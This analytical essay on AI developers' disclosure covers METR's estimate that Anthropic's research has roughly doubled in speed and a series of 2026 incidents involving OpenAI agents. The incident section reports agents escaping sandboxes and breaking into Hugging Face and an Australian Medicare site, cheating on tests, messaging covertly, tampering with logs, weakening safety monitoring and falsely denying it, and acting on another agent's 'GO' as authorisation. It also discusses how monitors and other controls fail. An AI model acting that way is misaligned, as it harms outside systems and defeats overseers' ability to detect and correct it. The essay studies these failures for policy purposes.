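Companies also control the terms of outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers another section of the August report, that Anthropic could veto the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could say where redactions affected its findings, but Anthropic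 removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The commercial reason may be sound, but readers can't examine METR's conclusion without the missing evidence.

The gaps are likely to last because of companies' incentives. According to Charnock and colleagues, a company that admits its models work with little human oversight may attract public or regulatory scrutiny. They also see reasons to disclose, such as earning trust and looking better than competitors. Those reasons are weakest for companies with poor controls, so the companies outsiders most need to hear from may disclose the least.

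Companies' public claims are often too vague to check. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra has a stake in the matter as an employee of METR, which investigates AI companies. But the point about imprecision holds for Anthropic's statement that people supervise the work Claude leads, since almost any arrangement would fit it.

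So the fourth premise needs rewording. Developers now disclose a good deal, but they choose what to disclose, when, and in what words, and as a result outsiders don't learn some important facts.

### Whether outsiders would use the facts well

The weakest point in the argument is that outsiders might not make better decisions even if they had the facts. The US government may not want to act. Chan and Huamani write that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. In March 2025, METR asked the government to measure how far leading US developers had automated their research, but in the autumn of 2026 METR itself examined this at Anthropic, at the company's invitation.

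People with the necessary skills are also scarce. Kwon and Casper note that continuous oversight would need regulators or auditors with enough technical expertise to interpret what they see. A statement quoted in *The situation we are in*, from May 2026, describes METR and similar independent assessors as "woefully under-resourced", unable to build tests fast enough or keep up with developers' safety claims. METR has since reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. The money will help, but AI companies want to hire the same researchers who can do this work.

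Insiders know the most, which might lead them to make better decisions than outsiders would. After a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down some of their training to improve safety. Cotra replies that insiders and outsiders have different motives. Scientists outside the companies would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they stand to gain much less than employees do from going faster, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.

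Some evidence suggests that outsiders use access well. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, which are filters that detect harmful requests and answers. The testers found several ways around them, including techniques that worked on almost any request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. METR similarly found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. But these were specific faults that the companies wanted to fix. A government would need legal authority and the will to use it, as well as experts, to make a company bring back human review of its training code when doing so would slow the company down.

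Governments lack expertise partly because they lack information. A government has little reason to hire specialists in internal AI use if companies give it no information to review. Building such a team also takes time, and CSET's experts warned that automated AI research could be a source of "major strategic surprise". They disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were, but thought the possibility justified preparing now.

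AI companies would benefit as well as governments. Cotra says that their researchers read competitors' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how other companies handle problems such as monitoring. Rivals find it hard to share such details privately, for social and legal reasons, so they rely mainly on these publications, which are usually too general to copy. A detailed public account of how one company caught its agents misbehaving could improve decisions at another, even if no government official read it.

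Even if the information didn't help outsiders make better decisions, METR's point about fairness would remain. People who live near a chemical plant have some claim to know what it stores, even if they can't move away. Fairness would support giving the public a plain account of the risks and precautions. It would be a much weaker reason to give assessors access to a company's internal data, which makes sense only if they can do something useful with it.

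### What disclosure would cost

The sixth premise is the hardest to judge in general, because the harm from disclosure depends on who receives the information and how detailed it is. Companies worry about exposing trade secrets and spurring on their rivals. Anyone who holds their secrets also becomes a target for attackers. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called the incident a near miss.

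Charnock and colleagues think companies can avoid most of these drawbacks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details only to trusted assessors and regulators. This seems more plausible for facts about autonomy, controls and command than for the evidence Anthropic redacted, which concerned how fast its research was moving and why. A company can say that an expert reviews every change to its training pipeline without revealing how the pipeline works.

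## How much automation speeds up AI progress

A company may want to keep the speed of its research from rivals more than any other fact, but that speed also determines how long everyone else has to prepare. Governments need time to write laws, assessors to build and run safety tests, and hospitals and power companies to fix weaknesses in their software before attackers with better AI find them. Suppose a law takes two years to draft, pass and bring into force. If AI progress has doubled in speed, models will advance as far in those two years as they once would have in four, and the law may regulate systems that nobody uses any more.

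Information also goes out of date faster. If AI progress doubles in speed, four-month-old information leaves readers as far behind as eight-month-old information used to. Brinsa writes that when a model helps build its successor, the time between an internal advance and its disclosure becomes "the window in which oversight either happens or doesn't". AI can help with some of the preparation, such as finding software flaws for engineers to patch, but it can't do much to shorten a public consultation or a court case.

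The acceleration factor is the current speed of AI progress divided by its speed in a stated earlier period. A factor of 2 means one year now brings as much progress as two years did then. The acceleration factor is easy to confuse with how much faster AI makes a single task, or how much more a researcher gets done in a day. Those numbers are usually much larger, because research also includes work that AI doesn't speed up.

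### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose AI makes a share p of the work go s times as fast and leaves the rest alone. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the other part now takes p/s. The job therefore speeds up by this much:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% of its former time (50% for the other half and 5% for AI's half), so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does 80% of the work at that speed, the job takes 28% of its former time and goes about 3.6 times as fast.

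| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

If AI does half the work ten times as fast and the rest continues at its original speed, the whole project runs about 1.8 times as fast. Making AI's half instant would raise that only to 2 times, while extending the tenfold speed-up to 80% of the work would raise it to about 3.6 times. The share of work that remains slow therefore matters more than how quickly AI does the tasks it has already taken over. This is known as Amdahl's law, and it is a common objection to forecasts of very rapid progress. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies it to AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and predicts that the process will take substantially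 longer.

Real research can gain more or less than the formula suggests, because the formula applies to a fixed list of tasks and people change the list. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. But faster work in one place can create more work in another, as when engineers produce more code than their colleagues can review. The extra experiments also need chips, and they may be less useful than the ones people would have chosen when each took a day or two.

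The formula also describes only a single moment. A better model can speed up a larger share of the work, which brings the next model sooner, and that model may increase the share again. Meanwhile, researchers use up the easy discoveries faster. A company with a speedup of 1.8x today could reach 4x in a year or still be at 1.8x, depending on which effect is stronger.

### What METR found at Anthropic

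METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 is probably the most thorough attempt to measure a frontier developer's acceleration from the inside. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that also lists measurements of pre-training and later training, and forecasts for a future model. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

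The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any change, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

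The estimate also fell, to 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the lower figure a weaker reason to doubt the higher one. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make any normal period look fast by comparison.

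According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The company's unreleased models make that much harder to believe because they continue the faster trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Even an outsider with every public benchmark score would have lacked the best data for telling a lasting change from a single jump.

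METR based its overall judgement on more than this index. Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't have surprised them. They were less sure what the result meant for work without clear answers. A rough doubling seems the best single estimate, though it is considerably more certain that improvement sped up than by how much.

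METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress by October 2026. The figure is AI's share of the increase in speed, not its share of the research. If Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, for example, it would have been about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's contribution. METR called the judgement substantially uncertain and thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. They told METR that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although they saw "signs of life".

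Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. The missing evidence may not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Still, a reader who sees only the index has good reason to take 1.1 seriously, while METR had further evidence for a figure near 2 that it couldn't publish. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

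### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a companion review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", but in the private version it left open that the speed-up might be greater. According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

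In Anthropic's defence, its statement and METR's main estimate use different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR compared Anthropic's progress with an earlier period, so its figure also includes the effects of hiring and anything else that changed. If progress has doubled but would have reached about 1.2 times its old speed without AI, AI's contribution is a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The public statement could therefore be true even if METR is right about the doubling. But the private version contained enough doubt that Anthropic should have told readers about it.

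Anthropic's safety policy ties a threshold to a doubling of the rate of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks it already has.

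Cotra may be right, but METR's estimate doesn't quite show it. The policy compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, while METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included a slow stretch. Progress could therefore be twice as fast as METR's baseline but less than twice the fastest earlier rate. METR said only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its review of the February report had already criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automated it.

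### Why more code is not equally more progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, it is consistent with AI progress becoming twice as fast. Under the bottleneck formula, doing 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest at the same speed doubles the overall speed.

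People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned software tasks to be done with or without AI. Developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR (2026) later tested newer tools, developers from the original group seemed to take 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. The true gain could be much higher, because the later trial missed some of the developers and tasks that would have benefited most. In a separate METR (2026) survey, respondents said they worked three times as fast with AI, but that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

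Anthropic's output of code is less subjective, but it is also hard to interpret. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise in merged code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In the simplest model that Kwa (2026) used to interpret the rise, research output depends equally on code and on everything else researchers do, such as thinking and discussing results:

research output = √(code × other work)

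In Kwa's model, if researchers produce eight times as much code and their other work doesn't change, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The bottleneck formula gives a factor of 1.8 for a researcher who spends half the time coding and now codes eight times as fast. Kwa's model gives more because researchers can use the extra code, for instance to run an experiment they would once have skipped. Kwa found that the result stayed close to 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work.

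The larger difficulty is that today's lines of code may be worth less than the old ones. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early trial, developers produced between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If the true figure is 1.8, Anthropic's eightfold increase becomes about 4.4-fold, and researchers' output rises only 2.1 times. Researchers may also write barely useful code because it takes so little effort, or write more code because they enjoy working with AI. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, commented that Kwa's conclusion would not hold if AI used 1.5 times as many lines and about half of the code had very little value. Kwa considered about 2.5 a reasonable estimate, and suggested that Anthropic's internal data could resolve some of the doubts.

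Faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same amount, because they also need computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed-up in progress = (speed-up in researchers' work)^0.55 × (increase in computing)^0.45

If computing power stays constant, AI progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.8 when researchers work 2.8 times as fast. They would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress.

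Cotra thinks research labour would have to speed up roughly tenfold for AI progress to double. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If each accounts for half of the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

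Even a fourfold productivity gain would greatly change how people work. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI would have to be as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each real one, for meetings and thinking as well as coding. In April 2026, Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had achieved such a gain.

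The assumptions behind Cotra's ten and Kwa's 3.5 both seem reasonable, so neither number deserves much weight. Outsiders can't reliably infer the speed of progress from a company's claims about productivity, or productivity from the speed of progress. Direct measurements of both would be much more useful.

### The intelligence-explosion argument

If AI has already doubled the speed of research at one company, it might later speed up research far more. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". GovAI's September 2026 paper contains a modern version of this argument. Its authors include Alan Chan, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

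Only thousands of researchers work on the most advanced AI today. Because a company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more. These systems would then help build better ones, increasing the effective workforce again. The paper calls the evidence preliminary, but argues that this loop could overcome both the growing difficulty of new discoveries and the tasks that are hard to automate. Years of AI progress could then happen in months or less, with little or no human oversight of the research and before society could adapt to dangers such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

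Millions of copies would not do the work of millions of independent researchers, partly because they would compete for the same chips. Salvaggio (2026) adds in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that agents with the same training tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas, while recursive self-improvement needs variety. If all the copies make the same mistake, having a thousand of them is not much better than having one. Companies could reduce this problem by training different models or giving them different information, though that is harder than making copies.

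The time needed to build each generation may matter even more. If the first new generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. But if training and testing always take at least three months, the company can never produce more than four generations a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per generation rapidly approaches zero. Recent economic models had made such growth look easier to reach.

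This is less reassuring than it sounds. The same paper describes growth that keeps accelerating without ever running away, and a government that needs two years to pass a law could still be far too slow to keep up with four generations a year. More efficient algorithms can also shorten experiments and training runs, so the three-month minimum might not last.

In the most recent evidence, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. However, METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks is redacted, so readers can't judge which ones it considered or how thoroughly. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, extending the trend leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one change of pace whose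 size is so uncertain. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without people. Such a system might set off an intelligence explosion, but it could also be limited by the same shortage of chips as the human researchers before it.

The experts CSET gathered in July 2025 disagreed about whether automation was more likely to make AI progress accelerate or plateau. Some observers saw AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Later results from METR count against an early plateau, at least at Anthropic, but they don't show whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

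### Whether sceptics have reason to want the data

Salvaggio gives two reasons to doubt that METR's findings bring recursive self-improvement much closer. The first is that benchmarks favour problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers also train their models by rewarding correct answers to such problems, so rising scores aren't surprising. Coding suits this method well. In one of Anthropic's recurring tests, a model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that models reached about three times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic's overall progress sped up far less.

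In a 2026 study that Salvaggio describes, agents worked on the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Open-ended research has no answer key, so the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could set up the software, but they didn't respond properly to feedback or start over when an approach had clearly failed. This is consistent with Epoch AI's test, in which agents reached only 15% of the gain from a human-designed training technique. These failures are stronger evidence against an imminent explosion than against METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks. Agents that handle those tasks can speed up progress even if people still have to choose every research direction.

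Salvaggio's other reason is Anthropic's financial interest. METR's assessment appeared about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, in which the company hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. Investors may pay more for a company whose models seem about to improve themselves. Salvaggio says that Anthropic commissioned the assessment. This may give the wrong impression, because METR took no payment, but Anthropic did invite METR and control what it could publish. Tom's Hardware similarly pointed out that Anthropic's figures on AI-written code were unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public.

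Anthropic's behaviour is hard to explain as hype alone. In August it described its acceleration more modestly in public than in private, and in November it withheld evidence that METR had found informative. But a company about to sell shares has reasons to look fast to investors and cautious to regulators, so outsiders shouldn't rely on its wording to judge whether the speedup is large or small.

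Sceptics therefore have good reason to want the data, which would let them test their explanations. Those who think hiring caused the speed-up could compare it with staff numbers, and those who suspect Anthropic tuned its models to the tests could ask for results on problems the company had never seen. Salvaggio complains that METR doesn't report which kinds of tests it evaluated, which only more disclosure can resolve. If the sceptics are right, proof would also help them, since governments might otherwise pass costly rules to prevent an intelligence explosion that was never going to happen.

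Greenblatt and METR's team study this subject for a living, but according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If Anthropic had not given METR access, they might still hold those views, and readers would have no good way to tell whether their forecasts were too low.

CSET warned that new evidence may not resolve the dispute between experts, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who expects an explosion could see Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's model development as a step towards 100%, while someone who expects a plateau could reply that this was the easiest part to automate. CSET's experts still thought better access to such indicators would be valuable, since existing benchmarks weren't enough to measure or forecast the automation of research.

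Repeated measurements would be more decisive than a single one. If AI speeds up only half of the work, the acceleration factor should level off near 2 even as models improve. If it rises to 3 and then 5 without faster growth in computing or staff, the slow work is limiting progress less. Anthropic has proposed publishing three measurements, which cover how much research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing, but not the speed of progress itself. Sceptics especially would want that figure, along with results from open-ended research, where they expect AI to do worst.

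## Incidents inside AI companies and the controls meant to prevent them

A model can do harm from inside the company that built it without setting off an intelligence explosion, or even speeding up research much. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into another company's servers and into an Australian government website. OpenAI found out about both break-ins only afterwards.

### How an internal model can cause harm

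The simplest way an AI agent can cause harm inside a company is by making a mistake. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, July 2026), an entry in an intergovernmental database of AI incidents, recorded that a model OpenAI sells had deleted customers' files and entire databases without their consent. An agent with similar permissions inside an AI company could delete research data. People make such mistakes too, but agents act far more often. Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion decisions in August. If one in a million had been a serious mistake, there would have been more than a thousand serious mistakes that month.

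A model may also pursue a goal further than anyone wanted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, were taking a very hard cybersecurity test and looked for solutions in other people's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they believed the grader also checked how they had found it. It did not, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

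Bad behaviour during training can shape the finished model. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, so a model that cheats without being caught learns to cheat more. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion had reinforced complex cheating, which became more common during the run. An agent may also undermine safety research by reporting that a test found no problems when the test never ran properly.

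The other two dangers involve people. A thief who takes over an agent can reach whatever the agent can reach, possibly including the files of the company's best model. And an employee who wants to steal data or spy on colleagues could give an agent a job that might previously have taken several people, any of whom could have refused.

Wide permissions make all these harms larger, and little review makes them last longer. A bad change to the training data lasts a day if an expert checks daily, but much longer if nobody checks. A thief or dishonest employee needs only one account if its permissions are wide, and with little review, nobody asks why an agent is copying files overnight.

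Both conditions seem to be common. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR studied internal agents at four leading companies in early 2026 and found that they often had permissions comparable to those of employees. It also reports that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what the agents did. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

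### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion began as a problem inside OpenAI. In May, agents in training found ways to use the internet and leave each other messages, although OpenAI had not enabled either in many of their training environments. One of its teams noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed the weaknesses it had found. The leaders handling the outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. Within days the agents were in contact again, and from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

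OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. By then, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. On 28 July, OpenAI said its models had also compromised accounts on other platforms, according to a letter to the company from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

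METR's president, Chris Painter, gave a clearer account of the scale when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated. Painter called the intrusion "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

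In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) wrote that it was critical for policymakers to have reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems. METR had such information because OpenAI had let outsiders in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to it.

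The Australian incident began when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

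SiliconANGLE reports that agents also left about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki, and that outside researchers discovered them. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident separately. In a September statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the posts similar to misbehaviour it had already described publicly. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

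On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents later falsely denied it. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The cases matter more than their size suggests because the agents changed one of the systems that staff rely on to detect misbehaving agents.

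| Incident | What was affected | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When outsiders were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public wiki | A disused German wiki, with about 17,000 posts | Exact date unclear | Weeks before its statement, according to Reuters | September, after outside researchers found the posts |
| Hugging Face | Dozens of Hugging Face servers, some private data, accounts on other platforms, and OpenAI's own research systems | 10–13 July, after related activity inside OpenAI from May | Early signs in late May; alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 21 July |
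| Medicare portal | Files and settings on a statistics server; possibly three other government systems | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | The agency on 10 September; the public by 24 September |
| Weakened monitoring | OpenAI's own safety monitoring | Shortly before 20 October | Exact date unclear | 20 October |

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu notes. The earliest was from April, and two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them in late July, according to Silicon Canals.

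The delays had more than one cause. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to tell the agency. Noticing sooner would have required better monitoring, but OpenAI could have chosen to tell the agency sooner, or been required to by a legal deadline like those some governments set for reporting incidents. OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating and then give a detailed account, but it has since said it should have shared preliminary findings earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

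In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after it connected its agents to the intrusion. But about seven weeks had passed between its staff first observing the agents' behaviour and the alert in July. A reporting deadline that started when the company identified an intrusion would not have shortened that delay.

The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI and the government could have avoided most of this delay by agreeing in advance on whom to call. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face case on 24 July, nobody had told it that an OpenAI agent had been inside a government server five weeks earlier.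 OpenAI itself apparently hadn't found out yet.

### What outsiders need to know about each control

Companies limit what agents can access, monitor what they do, keep logs, have people review the agents' work, and give someone the power to stop them. A company could truthfully say it has all five controls and still be badly protected, so outsiders need to know not only whether each control exists but also what share of the agents' activity it covers, whether anyone has tested it by trying to defeat it, and who responds to alarms.

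**Permissions** determine which files, systems and networks an agent can use. OpenAI ran the agents in the Hugging Face case inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It had tested the sandbox, but the agents found flaws unknown to the company. A test can rule out only the kinds of escape that the testers tried, so an outsider would want to know how recent the test was and how capable the tested models were. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. That makes the other controls more important, and it is a strong reason to deny agents permission to change them, including even a very good monitor.

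**Monitoring** means watching what agents do, usually with another model, and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. Before July, OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working. These monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents' work, but not the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. If OpenAI had told a senator in June that it monitored its internal agents, the statement would have been true but misleading.

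OpenAI later estimated that its late-August monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because it doesn't use the monitor OpenAI had in July and was made after the course of the incident was known. Still, it suggests that coverage was a bigger problem than the monitoring technology. Outside testing in 2026 found gaps in the coverage of internal monitoring, and OpenAI then extended its own coverage.

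Monitoring every agent wouldn't be enough if the monitor couldn't interpret what it read. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that people could not fully follow. He said there was no reliable technical solution yet. Outsiders should therefore ask what share of misbehaviour a monitor catches in tests, as well as how many agents it watches.

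**Logging** records what agents did so that people can investigate afterwards. OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident by searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. Without those records, the Australian government might never have heard about it. But a log reveals an incident only when somebody reads it, and in this case nearly two months passed first. Agents may also tamper with logs, and Painter told senators that the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to do so. An outsider would need to know what the company records, how long it keeps the records, and whether the agents can alter them.

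**Human review** depends on reviewers understanding the work and on agents recognising who is entitled to approve it. During the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, but a company can't rely on such refusals. It should be able to say which actions need a person's approval and whether an agent can technically proceed without it. It could test its reviewers by slipping harmful changes into their queue and counting how many they catch.

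Being able to stop an agent helps only if the people who can stop it know that they should. OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity tests in early July and then restarted them, even though one of its teams had seen warning signs in May. Senator Hawley called the decision to keep testing reckless, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. That is harsh on the people who made the decision, who seem not to have known what their colleagues had seen, but it is fair to the company, which had the information and didn't get it to them.

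OpenAI says it has since set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. Thousands of agents can do a lot in that time, and OpenAI says it ultimately wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. According to OpenAI, a separate monitor for long-running agents can already pause a session, but the user then decides whether to continue. A researcher close to a deadline may be too willing to do so.

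OpenAI tested that monitor by replaying a small set of earlier cases in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Outsiders should want this kind of evidence about every control. The evidence is limited, though, because a monitor that catches past misbehaviour may miss new kinds, and because the company chose the cases and graded the results itself.

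### How reassuring the record is

One could reply that these incidents did rather little damage and that the public knows about them because companies chose to publish them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which researchers at Apollo Research wrote for policymakers, grades incidents by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to interrupt).

On both measures, the incidents of 2026 were far from the worst possible. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records. Hugging Face lost only limited private data and contained the intrusion within days.

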